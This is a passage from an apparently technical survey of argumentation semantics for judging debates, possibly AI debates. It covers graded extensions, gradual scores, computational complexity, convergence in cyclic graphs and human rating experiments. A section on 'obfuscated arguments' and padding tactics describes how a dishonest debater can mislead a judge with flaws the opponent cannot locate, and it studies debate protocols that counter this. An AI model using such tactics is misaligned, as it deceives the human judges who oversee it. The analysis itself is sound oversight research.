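Several semantics combine features of both outputs. Grossi and Modgil (2018), in *On the Graded Acceptability of Arguments in Abstract and Instantiated Argumentation*, keep extensions but use two numbers, m and n, to vary how well a set must defend its members. A set defends an argument at level (m, n) if fewer than m of the argument's attackers face fewer than n counterattacks from the set. Level (1, 1) is Dung's ordinary definition, in which every attacker must face at least one counterattack. Level (1, 2) requires at least two counterattacks on each attacker, and level (2, 2) allows one attacker to face fewer than two.

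A third number, ℓ, relaxes the ban on conflict, so that each member of the set must have fewer than ℓ attackers within the set. Grossi and Modgil prove that a grounded extension exists whenever n and ℓ are both at least m. They then rank one argument at least as high as another if it passes every standard that the other passes. In their example, the presumption of a suspect's innocence is stronger when the claims of motive and opportunity both have replies than when only one does.

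In the graph with ten answered objections, c passes level (1, 1) and none of the objections do. But each objection passes level (2, 2) because it has only one attacker, while c fails that level because none of its attackers faces two replies. As a result, c ranks neither above nor below the objections. Padding can therefore remove c's lead over the objections but cannot push c below them, whereas under the h-categorizer it does. The method needs no base scores, so it also cannot distinguish a weak last objection from a strong one.

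Blümel and Thimm's own ranking more reliably keeps accepted arguments above rejected ones. It counts the steps needed to build an admissible set containing the argument, starting from the smallest admissible sets. Argument c takes two steps with one answered objection and eleven with ten, because all the replies have to come first. Padding still lowers c's rank, but the objections always rank below c because they belong to no admissible set.

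Other researchers start from degrees and build extensions. Bauer (2023), in *Creating New Extension-Based Semantics Based On Gradual Semantics in Abstract Argumentation*, tests three conditions for accepting an argument:

- Its degree exceeds a threshold.
- The degree of each of its attackers is below a threshold.
- Its degree exceeds that of each of its attackers.

A threshold that is too low can accept arguments that contradict each other. With base scores of 1, the h-categorizer gives 1 to b and 0.618 to each of the two traces in the code change. A threshold of 0.6 would accept all three, although the traces contradict each other. Bauer therefore also considers lowering the threshold only as far as the accepted set remains admissible. This restores consistency, but debaters can still exploit it by padding. After ten answered objections, c has a lower degree than the objections, so no threshold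 can accept c without accepting them too. The max-based rule avoids this. Amgoud and Beuselinck's theorem shows that, under this rule with base scores of 1, the arguments with degrees above 0.618 are exactly the grounded extension, which makes 0.618 a natural threshold.

A program could also compute extensions first and then use a ranking to choose among them, as Bonzon, Delobelle and colleagues explore in *Combining Extension-Based Semantics and Ranking-Based Semantics for Abstract Argumentation*. For the code change, it would have to choose between {b, d}, which rules out release, and {b, c, e}, which allows it. If it compared their lowest-ranked members under the h-categorizer, it would choose {b, d}, because c ranks last. That would decide the password dispute in favor of blocking release even though the two traces are equally strong, so a judge would do better to see both extensions.

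*Extension-ranking Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (2025) ranks all sets of arguments, including those that are not extensions. A judge could use such a ranking to compare their own position with a more consistent one.

Wang and Shen (2024), in *Bilateral Gradual Semantics for Weighted Argumentation*, give each argument two degrees, one for acceptability and one for rejectability. For an argument x with a single attacker y, their introductory example uses these formulas:

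acceptability(x) = base score(x) / (1 + acceptability(y) / (1 + rejectability(y)))

rejectability(x) = acceptability(y) / (1 + acceptability(y))

In one example, a cautious politician compares two ways to pay for infrastructure. Raising corporate taxes has a base score of 0.6 and faces an objection with a base score of 0.2. Raising individual taxes has a base score of 0.8 and faces an objection with a base score of 0.6. Both proposals get an acceptability of 0.5, but the corporate tax has a rejectability of 0.17 and the individual tax has 0.38, so the politician might prefer the corporate tax. A single score of 0.5 for each proposal would hide this difference.

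The formulas also give more credit for a reply than the h-categorizer does. In the dispute about the load test, with base scores of 1, c gets an acceptability of 0.75 instead of 0.667, because a rejectable objection lowers the score less. c still has a rejectability of 0.33, so an answered objection continues to count against it. Judges can use rejectability to see how much opposition a claim faces, but someone would have to explain why the two scores do not add up to 1.

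### Objections that nobody can state

None of these rules, whether they return labels or degrees, can account for an objection that is missing from the graph because the other debater did not find the flaw.

Researchers call arguments with hidden flaws like the ones *Debate update* describes "obfuscated arguments". In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) define the problem as one debater efficiently producing a dishonest argument that the other cannot efficiently refute. They credit Barnes with showing in 2020 that the debate protocols of the time would fail if both debaters were equally capable but had limited computing power.

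Suppose an argument for c has 99 steps that must all be true, and each has an independent 99% chance of being true. The chance that the whole argument holds is 37%. If a program records the steps as 99 separate supports for c, each with a base score of 0.99, DF-QuAD gives c a degree of almost exactly 1, because it treats each step as an independent reason that would be nearly enough by itself.

An honest opponent might object that one of the 99 steps must be wrong without being able to say which. If the graph allows this objection as an attack on c, grounded semantics rejects c until someone answers it. But a dishonest debater could make the same objection to a sound argument of the same length. If the graph allows only attacks on specific steps, grounded semantics accepts the obfuscated argument. A gradual semantics needs a base score for the vague objection, and that score would have to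 express how likely it is that a step is wrong, which is what the judge is trying to find out.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to solve the problem in 2025 by changing the rules of debate. In their prover-estimator debate, one debater breaks a claim into subclaims and the other estimates the probability of each. According to Li and colleagues, the protocol avoids obfuscated arguments when a question can be broken down so that small errors in the subclaims do not overturn the answer. Its guarantee holds on average over many questions, and the strategy that defeats a dishonest debater may depend in complicated ways on what that debater does.

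The protocol that Li and colleagues propose covers the same class of questions but asks for yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities:

1. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. A rule agreed in advance, such as a majority vote, must yield her claim from these answers.
2. Bob checks how sensitive the claim is to errors in the answers. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses.
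3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters, and the debate continues on that subclaim.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice claims that two thirds of the papers meet this test. If the assumption is unjustified, she has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob then has at least a one in four chance of catching an error by checking one of her supporting papers at random. If she relies on 50 papers out of 99, a single error could overturn the majority, so Bob can object that her claim is too sensitive to error.

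To measure sensitivity in general, Bob gives each subclaim a weight. He makes the sum of the weights, ρ, as small as possible while ensuring that any set of answers whose reversal would overturn Alice's claim has a total weight of at least 1. He then picks one subclaim at random, each with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's claim is false, her wrong answers form one of these sets, so Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. He doesn't need to know which answers are wrong, whereas an ordinary attack in an argument graph has to name its target.

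With sensitivity ρ and d rounds, the chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρᵈ. For example, with 99 subclaims at each step, a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, a full check would cover about 970,000 final subclaims. A single run of the protocol has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching Alice, and about 190 runs raise that to 95%. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and that no protocol that can only put questions to the judge can manage with substantially fewer questions.

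The protocol excludes some sound arguments. A claim that needs all 99 steps to be true has a sensitivity of 99, so under a limit of 10 Alice would lose even if every step were correct. Li and colleagues consider this restriction natural, because an argument deserves suspicion if it depends on fuzzy human judgement at each step and fails when any one step is wrong. This reasoning is persuasive for social science but less so for a long mathematical proof, where people can check each step exactly. The theorems also model the human judge as a fixed source of answers, so they do not cover a judge whose answer depends on how a debater phrases the question.

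A developer could add a sensitivity check to argument graphs. Before showing a label, the program could count the arguments that would each change the label if removed. For example, if claim c faces ten objections and each has one reply, c is accepted, but removing any one of the replies would make it rejected. A judge who saw that count would know how much the label depends on each reply, even if nobody has found a flaw in any of them.

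## What makes the outputs hard to compute

A program that tests whether deleting any single argument would change a label has to recompute the labels after each deletion. Under grounded semantics, this takes little computation. Each round of the labelling procedure checks every attack, and there are at most as many rounds as arguments. The longest of the parliamentary debates has 198 arguments and about 19,500 pairs, so even if every pair were an attack, the procedure would need fewer than four million checks. A laptop could repeat it for all 198 deletions in a few seconds. Other semantics can require far more computation, mainly because of cycles.

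### The cost of finding extensions

Dvořák (2012), in *Computational Aspects of Abstract Argumentation*, sets out how hard the questions behind a judge's tool are in the worst case:

| Question | Grounded | Preferred | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does at least one extension contain this argument? | P-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Does every extension contain it? | P-complete | Π₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |
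| Is this set an extension? | P-complete | coNP-complete | in P |
| Does an extension exist? | always | always | NP-complete |

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. The classes differ in what a program needs in order to answer:

- P contains the questions that a program can answer in polynomial time. The P-complete ones probably gain little from extra processors, because a program has to follow a long chain of defeats link by link.
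- NP contains the questions for which a program can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". For c, the claim that the code change is safe, the evidence is the set {b, c, e}. A program can confirm that no member attacks another, that b answers a and that e answers d, but finding such a set may take a long search.
- coNP contains the questions for which a program can quickly check the evidence for a "no". The set {b, d} is enough to show that some stable extension leaves out c.
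- Π₂ᴾ contains questions of the form "for every x, is there a y that passes a quick check?" Every preferred extension contains an argument exactly when every admissible set can grow into an admissible set that contains the argument. Argument c fails because {d} cannot grow to include it.

No known method solves every NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and Π₂ᴾ-complete problems are at least as hard. The difficulty comes from contradictions like the one between the two traces. Suppose there are 20 pairs of witnesses, the two witnesses in each pair contradict each other, and each objection to a release fails if the judge believes at least one of three particular witnesses. To find out whether any preferred extension accepts the release, a program must look for a choice of one witness from each pair that answers every objection. This is the satisfiability problem from logic, a standard NP-complete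 problem, and Dvořák uses graphs of this kind in hardness proofs. Twenty pairs allow 2²⁰ choices, or about a million. The grounded procedure is fast here because it leaves every witness undecided instead of searching through these choices.

If a graph has no stable extension, every argument is sceptically accepted under stable semantics, because no extension leaves it out. Adding an unconnected cycle of three attacks to the code change example would therefore make both c and d sceptically accepted, although d attacks c. A tool should first check that a stable extension exists. Dvořák reports that the combined question, whether an extension exists and every extension contains the argument, is complete for Dᴾ, the class of questions that join one NP question to one coNP question.

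### Why two-sided debates are easier

These are worst cases, and Dvořák also studies types of graph that a program can evaluate efficiently. One is the bipartite graph, whose arguments fall into two groups with attacks only between the groups. A debate has this form if each side attacks only the other side's arguments. The code change does, with b, c and e on one side and a and d on the other. A short procedure then replaces the search:

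1. Take all the arguments on one side.
2. Remove any argument that has an attacker which none of the remaining arguments attacks.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

The survivors are the arguments on that side that appear in at least one preferred extension. In the code change, b, c and e all survive. On the other side, a does not survive because nothing attacks b, while d survives because it attacks e. If an argument survives and none of its attackers do, every preferred extension contains it. Only b meets this condition here.

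A single disagreement within one side can break this pattern. If two engineers who favor release give incompatible explanations of the failed load test, their arguments attack each other within one group. Dvořák's results on tree-width, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree, still help here. For a fixed tree-width, the running time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph, though it can rise steeply as the tree-width increases. If most replies in a debate each answer only one earlier argument, the graph will be close to a tree.

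For other graphs, developers can translate the question into a logical formula and give it to an existing solver. The International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA) compares programs that answer such questions. Its 2025 round aimed to assess the state of the art on a varied set of test graphs (Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner, *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation*). Wallner (2026, *ICCMA 2025*) announced the final results in February 2026.

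ICCMA's *Results and Data* reports scores for six programs that decide whether at least one complete extension contains a given argument. The answer is the same for preferred extensions, because every complete extension lies inside a preferred one. The top three programs, mutoksia, fudge and scallop, scored 88.2, 89.4 and 93.6 (lower is better), while the last scored 510.7. On the same question for stable extensions, fudge came first with 72.9 and mutoksia second with 75.4. The choice of program matters, but these scores don't measure how long a debate graph would take. Most debate graphs should be easier than competition graphs, because a tool can run the grounded procedure first and then search only among the arguments that procedure leaves undecided.

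### Degrees without cycles

In a graph without cycles, a program working towards the root claim computes each degree only once. If d no longer attacks e and every base score is 0.5, the h-categorizer gives 0.5 to b and e, then 0.333 to a and d, and finally 0.5 / (1 + 0.667) = 0.3 to c. Potyka (2018), in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)*, proves that one such pass is enough for any semantics that combines attackers and supporters and then adjusts the base score. The running time is proportional to the size of the graph if both steps are quick.

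This result treats each calculation as one step, however many digits the numbers have. Under quadratic energy with base scores of 1, a chain of attacks gives degrees of 1, 1/2, 4/5, 25/41 and 1681/2306. The fractions roughly double in length with each argument, so the exact degree at the end of a chain of 40 would have more than 100 billion digits. Programs therefore round, which does little harm unless the degree is very close to a threshold.

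If an argument graph has cycles, repeatedly updating its scores may never settle on final values. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues* (2026) avoids this by considering only graphs without cycles, which it describes as a common assumption. *The Inverse Problem for Argumentation Gradual Semantics* (2022) excludes DF-QuAD on the grounds that its designers intended it only for such graphs. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón, 2025) allows a semantics to return "undefined" instead of a number. A judge's tool should also return "undefined" when scores don't settle, since the last number computed before the program stopped may mean nothing.

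Cycles may be rare in practice. Only 7 of the 600 graphs that researchers extracted from debates had cycles, and the degrees settled within eight steps in every run. But a real dispute over evidence can easily produce a cycle, as the two traces do.

### The two traces under DF-QuAD

With base scores of 1, DF-QuAD requires d = 1 − e and e = 1 − d. A program that starts both degrees at 1 and updates them together gets 0 for both, then 1, and keeps alternating forever. The degree of c alternates with them. A tool would give the release a degree of 1 if it stopped after 100 rounds and 0 if it stopped after 101.

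Updating one argument at a time ends the alternation but makes the result depend on the update order. If the program updates d first, d falls to 0 and e stays at 1. If it updates e first, the reverse happens. Both results satisfy the equations, so the order of the arguments in a file would decide whether the code looked safe.

Since the equations only require d and e to add up to 1, and b reduces a to 0, the degree of c equals that of e and can be any number from 0 to 1:

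| Degree of d | Degree of e | Degree of c | Corresponding labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | preferred extension {b, d} |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | grounded extension {b}, with c, d and e undecided |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | preferred extension {b, c, e} |

A program can reach the middle row by damping the updates, so that each degree moves only part of the way to its new value. If d and e both start at 1 and move a tenth of the way each time, they go to 0.9, 0.82 and 0.756, and eventually settle at 0.5. But they both settle at 0.5 only because they started equal. Damped updates preserve the difference between the two degrees, so starting values of 0.9 for d and 0.5 for e would lead to 0.7 and 0.3.

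Lowering both base scores to 0.99 gives the equations a single solution, in which each trace scores about 0.497. If only e is lowered to 0.99 and d stays at 1, the equations become d = 1 − e and e = 0.99 × (1 − d). The only solution is d = 1 and e = 0, which reduces c to 0. Swapping the two base scores gives c a score of 1. A difference of 0.01 in a language model's stated confidence would therefore decide the release. Developers who use DF-QuAD on graphs with cycles should keep base scores well below 1.

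### Conditions for a unique answer

Potyka gives a general condition that rules out such problems. Suppose that a small change in the degrees of an argument's attackers and supporters changes the argument's own degree by at most λ times as much. If λ is below 1 for every argument, each round of updates is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two sets of degrees closer together. The updates therefore converge to the same answer from any starting degrees.

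The test also shows how many rounds a program has to run. After k rounds, every degree is within λᵏ of its final value, so an error of at most ε takes about log ε / log λ rounds. Under DF-QuAD, λ is at most the number of attackers and supporters times the larger of the base score and 1 minus the base score. With base scores of 0.5, λ is 0.5 for each trace, and ten rounds bring the error below 0.001. With base scores of 0.99, the same accuracy takes about 687 rounds. With base scores of 1, λ is 1, so λᵏ doesn't shrink and convergence is no longer guaranteed.

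Argument c fails the test even with base scores of 0.5, because it has two attackers and 2 × 0.5 = 1. This doesn't matter, since c is not part of the cycle. A program can compute c once, after the scores of d and e stop changing.

For the Euler-based semantics, λ stays below 1 if no argument has more than four attackers and supporters in total. Potyka's general bound for quadratic energy is stricter than necessary because it assumes a slope of up to 2, while the steepest slope of D² / (1 + D²) is about 0.65. The two traces therefore pass the test even with base scores of 1, and 0.682 is their only possible shared degree. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) extends this kind of guarantee to graphs in which several arguments can attack jointly.

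A developer can also make a graph's scores converge by weakening attacks and supports, but the scores then respond less to the debate. Potyka considers a claim with a base score of 0.9 and one attacker, also at 0.9. Quadratic energy gives the claim a score of 0.498. If the formula first divides the attack by 5, the claim scores 0.873, so a judge would hardly notice the objection. One combination that always converges uses only the strongest attacker and supporter, then applies the Euler-based adjustment. It can never move a score more than 0.25 from its base.

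Rules without supports can avoid this trade-off. Libman and colleagues prove that a large family of semantics, including the h-categorizer, the max-based rule and the card-based rule, always converges to a single answer, even when attacks form cycles. This is a good reason to prefer one of these rules to DF-QuAD for a graph with only attacks, although the h-categorizer is still vulnerable to padding.

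### Updating in continuous time

Potyka's other remedy is to make the steps smaller without weakening the arguments. Each degree moves continuously towards the value that the formula currently gives it:

rate of change of a degree = value from the formula − current degree

Ordinary updating approximates this process crudely, with a step size of 1. A program can approximate it better by taking many small steps, which amounts to damping the updates.

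Potyka's example has two arguments with base scores of 0.9 and 0.1, each of which attacks itself and supports the other. Under DF-QuAD, ordinary updates end up alternating between two states, with one argument near 1 and the other near 0. A step size of 0.8 is still too large for the degrees to converge, but with 0.5 they settle at about 0.64 and 0.36.

Potyka proves that the continuous process always follows a unique path from given starting values. If it settles, the result satisfies the original formula. In graphs without cycles, and in graphs that pass the contraction test, the process always settles at the same answer as ordinary updating. Cyclic graphs in general have no such guarantee. Even when the process settles, the answer may not be unique, as the traces with base scores of 1 show.

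*A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems* (Potyka, 2018) explains that the quadratic energy process settles if the graph's cycles contain only supports, because the degrees can then only rise and cannot exceed 1. The process also settled in many of 3,000 random graphs, some with thousands of arguments. In the most troublesome graph, a first argument supports k others, each of which supports the same k further arguments, and these all attack the first. The first argument has a base score of 1 and the rest have a base score of 0. The degrees swing up and down but settle for both k = 3 and k = 10. Potyka had found no graph where the swings continue forever and suspected that none existed.

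Adding one more layer of supports appears to produce a graph whose degrees never settle, even when they are updated in small steps. Suppose the first argument supports ten others, which all support a second ten, which all support a third ten, and the third ten all attack the first argument. The formula then has only one solution, in which the first argument has a degree of about 0.157. A standard stability calculation shows that small departures from this solution grow, so the degrees keep swinging. Few debates would produce a graph like this, but it suggests that small steps do not always lead to a solution. A search of papers from 2025 onwards found neither a general proof of convergence nor a published counterexample.

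Potyka's software stops once every rate of change is below 0.0001, and the tutorial recommends a time limit for graphs that take too long. If a degree is still swinging between 0.8 and 0.9 when time runs out, the program can report that range, and a judge would learn more from it than from either number alone. Other formulas need the same precaution. For example, the rectified-linear rule of Alfano and colleagues can also alternate forever in some cyclic graphs.

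### Irrational degrees and thresholds

Even a unique answer may be impossible to write exactly as a decimal. The h-categorizer gives the two traces with base scores of 1 a score of (√5 − 1) / 2, rounded above to 0.618. This number is irrational, so no fraction or finite decimal equals it. Updates from a starting value of 1 give 1/2, 2/3, 3/5, 5/8, 8/13 and so on, alternately too low and too high, and never reach the answer.

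The error is too small to matter to a judge who only reads the number, but it can matter if a program compares the number with a threshold. Under the max-based rule with base scores of 1, the same number is the natural threshold between accepted and undecided arguments. If a developer rounds it to 0.618, both traces exceed the threshold, and the program accepts two arguments that contradict each other. A threshold of 0.619 excludes the traces but also some accepted arguments. In a chain where each argument attacks the next, the ninth is accepted with a degree of 34/55, or about 0.6182. With more decimal places, the same problem occurs in longer chains. The grounded procedure gives these labels without rounding, so a program that needs them should use it.

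The same difficulty arises when a program answers "true" for degrees above 0.5. If the error has a known limit, the program can keep calculating until the whole range of possible values is on one side of 0.5. But if the exact degree is 0.5, approximation alone will never determine the answer, and the program should report to the judge that the result is too close to call.

Three searches of arXiv found no complexity result on deciding whether a degree exceeds a given threshold in a graph with cycles, so it is unclear how hard this comparison is in general. It would therefore be wrong to say that degrees are always easier to compute than preferred extensions. Both are easy to compute in graphs without cycles.

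### Working backwards from a judge's degrees

A tool might also start from the degrees a judge considers right and work out which inputs would produce them. If the attacks are given and only the base scores are missing, this can be easier than computing degrees. Under the h-categorizer, each base score can be calculated directly from the degrees, even in a cycle. *The Inverse Problem for Argumentation Gradual Semantics* searched for base scores numerically, without a guarantee that suitable ones existed. Libman and colleagues have since solved the problem for the h-categorizer, the max-based rule and the card-based rule.

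The same paper also proves that, under each of these rules, for any set of attacks and any ranking of the arguments, some choice of base scores produces that ranking. This helps in fitting a graph to a judge's opinions, but it also lets whoever controls the base scores control the ranking.

Working out the attacks from the degrees is harder. In *Inferring Attack Relations for Gradual Semantics*, Oren and Yun (2022) ask whether, given every argument's base score and degree, any set of attacks could produce those degrees. This question is NP-complete for the h-categorizer and the card-based rule, but for the max-based rule a program can answer it in time proportional to the number of arguments.

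Suppose a judge gives the root claim a base score of 1 and a degree of 0.4. Under the h-categorizer, the degrees of its attackers must add up to 1.5, because 1 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.4. The program has to find arguments whose degrees have that total, which is the NP-complete subset-sum problem. In Oren and Yun's example, the numbers are 23, 94, 1, 37 and 40, the target is 100, and the solution is 23, 37 and 40. Trying every combination is easy with five numbers, but each added number doubles how many there are. Under the max-based rule, only the strongest attacker counts, so the program just needs one argument with the right degree.

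Oren and Yun accept that the problem has few direct applications, but suggest it could be a starting point for modelling an opponent. The exact version is also stricter than a judge needs, because nobody's stated degrees are precise. A tool could accept any set of attacks that comes close to matching them. But several sets might come equally close, and the tool could not identify which objections the judge had in mind.

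### Computing a real probability

In a probabilistic argument graph, each argument has a probability of being present. A possible world is one combination of present and absent arguments. If the arguments are independent, we get a world's probability by multiplying the probabilities of each argument's presence or absence in it. The probability that an argument is accepted is the total probability of the worlds in which it is accepted under the chosen semantics. This differs from the argument's degree, which is not a probability.

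Suppose a and c are certainly present in the code change, and b, d and e are present with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. This gives eight possible worlds. Grounded semantics accepts c if b is present and d is absent, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. It leaves c undecided if b, d and e are all present, with a probability of 0.24, and rejects c in the remaining worlds, with a probability of 0.36. If the inputs and the independence assumption are right, a judge can read these figures as ordinary probabilities.

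Each uncertain argument doubles the number of possible worlds, so 30 of them produce about a billion. Alfano, Calautti and colleagues (2023) prove in *Explainable acceptance in probabilistic and incomplete abstract argumentation frameworks* that computing the probability that an argument is accepted is FP^#P-hard. #P is a class of problems that involve counting solutions rather than deciding whether one exists. FP^#P contains everything a program could compute in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to such counting problems. The result holds even for grounded semantics on graphs without cycles, where labels and degrees are both easy to compute.

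Estimates take much less computation under grounded semantics. A program can draw random worlds, compute the labels in each and count how often c is accepted. About 10,000 draws will usually give the probability to within one percentage point, however many worlds there are. But the 2023 paper also proves, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, that no efficient method can guarantee an estimate within a given percentage of the true value. A judge could therefore use sampling to learn that a release is about 40% likely to be safe under the stated assumptions, but not to reliably distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a billion.

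## How people judge arguments that attack each other

People who read a dispute judge its arguments whether or not a program has computed labels or degrees for them. Since 2010, researchers have compared these judgments with the results of formal rules. Such experiments could study how people judge arguments unaided, what they endorse after thinking it over, and what helps them reach true answers. Almost all the evidence is about unaided judgment, and none of it comes from debates between AI systems.

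### Defended arguments recover, but not fully

Rahwan and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in 2010, with 20 participants and six sets of three arguments. In one set, argument A is that Alex's car will halt because its battery is not working. B is the counterargument that someone changed the battery today, so it works. C is a counterargument to B: the garage was closed today, so nobody changed the battery. Participants rated A's conclusion on a seven-point scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true". The average rating fell after B and rose after C, but not to its original level.

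If C attacks B and B attacks A, with no attacks in the other direction, all the standard extension-based semantics accept A. The ratings therefore only partly fit reinstatement. Several designers of gradual semantics have cited the ratings to support void precedence, the principle that an unattacked argument ranks above an attacked one.

In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen (2021) repeated the test with more people and tried to explain the result. They recruited 130 volunteers for each of three experiments and analysed the 309 complete responses. Each participant rated four of eight argument sets, six of which came from the 2010 study. When participants read the arguments one at a time, A's average rating was 5.61 on its own and 5.21 after all three arguments, which confirms the original finding.

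Rahwan and colleagues had suggested that participants set aside their own doubts for the sake of the experiment, and stop doing so once the experimenter raises an objection. If so, showing all three arguments at once should prevent the loss. But the second group saw all three at once and gave A an average of 5.12, not significantly different from 5.21.

Prakken and de Winter had proposed that one objection makes people think of others. The third group therefore began by reading general rules, such as the rule that a car will halt if its battery is not working. If so, knowing what could go wrong should have lowered their first rating of A and made the later drop smaller. Instead, they rated A higher than the first group did both times, and their ratings fell by a similar amount.

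The loss is smaller than most of the formulas would predict. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first group's ratings fell from 0.77 to 0.70. If all three arguments have a base score of 0.77, the h-categorizer lowers A to 0.54, quadratic energy to 0.62 and DF-QuAD to 0.63. The Euler-based semantics gives 0.70, but it also gives A 0.70 without C, whereas participants raised their ratings when they read C. The comparison is rough because participants did not rate B and C, and ratings may not behave like the degrees that the formulas compute.

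Even a reliable loss would support only part of void precedence, because the principle compares any unattacked argument with any attacked one, and these participants rated the same argument before and after an exchange. They also always read A first, so the order may have affected their ratings.

### Which way an attack points

Participants may also have seen a different graph from the one the researchers intended. The conclusion of B is that the battery works and the conclusion of A is that it doesn't, so each contradicts the other. If B and C also attack each other, grounded semantics leaves all three arguments undecided, so one would expect a lower rating for A.

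Before the main experiment of *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics* (2018), Cramer and Guillaume tested whether people saw the attacks from the 2010 study as running one way. They asked 27 students to accept, reject or leave undecided each argument in a pair, and inferred from the answers which argument the students thought attacked the other. They also asked 14 researchers in formal argumentation to identify the attacks directly. The students judged the attacks to be one-way in only 17% of cases, and the researchers in 44%. Most judgements were that the attacks were mutual.

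This weakens the 2010 result as evidence about reinstatement, and the 2021 replication has the same problem because it reused most of the same texts. It also matters for AI debate, because a judge may think two arguments attack each other when a program has recorded an attack in only one direction.

### Accept, reject or leave undecided

Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren (2014), in *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, compared people's conclusions with those of a formal system that can represent reasons for trusting one speaker over another. Each of 161 people recruited online read one of eight short texts. In one, a politician says that a region's citizens will be poorer if it becomes independent, and a financial expert presents a document showing that they won't. A longer version adds that recent research disputes the document. Readers could side with either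 speaker or say that they could not tell.

The formal system favours the second speaker in the short versions and neither speaker in the long ones. The table shows how many readers agreed with it:

| Topic | Short version: sided with the second speaker | Long version: could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | 50% | 63% |
| Politics | 63% | 68% |
| Used car | 68% | 52% |
| Romance | 69% | 16% |

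Across all four topics, 62% of readers agreed with the system on the short versions and 48% (40 of 84) on the long ones. The paper calls the second result a majority, but it is slightly less than half.

The subject affected readers' judgments. The short texts about the weather and the car have the same logical form, but 45% of readers could not decide about the weather, compared with 32% for the car. One reader explained that "all weather forecasts are notoriously inaccurate." In the long text about romance, 48% sided with the first speaker, although the system recommends neither speaker. The argument that restored the first speaker's position also had a different logical form in this text, so the subject may not be the only cause.

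Cramer and Guillaume's main experiment in 2018 used texts in which people had mostly recognised the intended attacks. The 130 students each marked three to five arguments as accepted, rejected or undecided. They answered alone, discussed the arguments in a small group and then gave a final individual answer. Of the experiments here, the two with this design come closest to measuring what people endorse on reflection. But the paper reports only the final answers, so it is unclear how much the discussion changed students' judgments, or whether some students went along with their group.

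Forty-five students judged the simple chain of three arguments. A large majority accepted A and C and rejected B, as all the standard semantics do. The exception was a news text in which A claimed that Donald Trump had shot a lion. Only 40% accepted A, and 40% rejected it.

The other two graphs have the same form as two versions of the load test dispute. In one, two explanations of the failed test contradict each other, but either would defeat the objection to release. In the other, three engineers accuse each other in a circle, and each of their statements would defeat the objection. The next table covers only the objection and the claim it attacks, because the semantics disagree about these two:

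| Graph and subject | Matched grounded | Matched preferred | Matched CF2 | Matched none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two explanations, science | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Two explanations, mathematics | 2.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Two explanations, news | 27.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 5% |
| Circle of three, science | 12% | 12% | 56% | 32% |

When there were two explanations, most students reasoned that the objection fails whichever one is true. Grounded semantics does not allow this conclusion, so a judge who saw only its labels might think the program had missed something obvious. The result for the circle is weaker because it comes from only 25 students and one text. The claim under attack in that text relied on an encyclopedia from 1962, so some students may have rejected the claim because its source was old.

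A year later, grounded semantics did much better. Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, used twelve larger graphs, with three to eight arguments each, and asked 61 students to judge six graphs each. The students imagined looking for treasure on an island where some inhabitants lie. Every attack was a statement that another islander was untrustworthy, so outside knowledge was of little use. Students saw the text and the graph together, and again discussed their answers in groups before finalising them.

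| Share of answers that matched | All 61 students | 49 consistent students | 27 who departed from grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 75.0% | 82.8% | 73.1% |
| CF2 | 75.5% | 82.2% | 79.8% |
| Preferred | 68.4% | 75.2% | 73.7% |

Students counted as consistent if more than 80% of their answers followed rules common to all the semantics, such as rejecting an argument when they had accepted one of its attackers. Cramer and Guillaume divide these students into two groups. They think 22 used a simple strategy of answering "undecided" whenever there was some reason for doubt, which grounded semantics predicts well. The other 27 seem to have worked through the possibilities, and CF2 predicted their answers best.

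The success of grounded semantics may be due more to the graphs than to how the students reasoned. It leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so someone who always answered "undecided" would match it on 80% of them, more than the students did on average. The division into two strategies is also rather loose, because a single consistent answer that differed from the grounded label was enough to put a student in the second group.

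CF2 matched the 27 students' judgments less well than preferred semantics did on two arguments in a graph with a cycle of six arguments. The students tended to reach a definite verdict on both, as preferred semantics does, while CF2 leaves them undecided. SCF2 avoids this problem in even cycles.

Cramer and Guillaume suggest that grounded semantics did better in 2019 because the material was harder and more students fell back on "undecided". The instructions may have contributed, since students were told in a worked example to leave two arguments undecided if they attack each other. If difficulty is the reason, judges of long debates might also become more cautious than the arguments warrant.

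Neither experiment tested whether people can use several extensions at once, because students gave only one answer per argument.

### Principles for degrees, with and without a graph

For gradual semantics, researchers have tested principles instead of whole formulas. *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics* (Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic, 2022) reports an experiment with 98 master's students in Belgrade who had no background in argumentation. All took a short tutorial with three example texts and their graphs, then answered three control questions. In each of 16 tasks, they read two to four arguments and rated each one's strength from 1 (very weak) to 4 (very strong). In these tasks, 57 students also saw the graph and 41 saw only the text.

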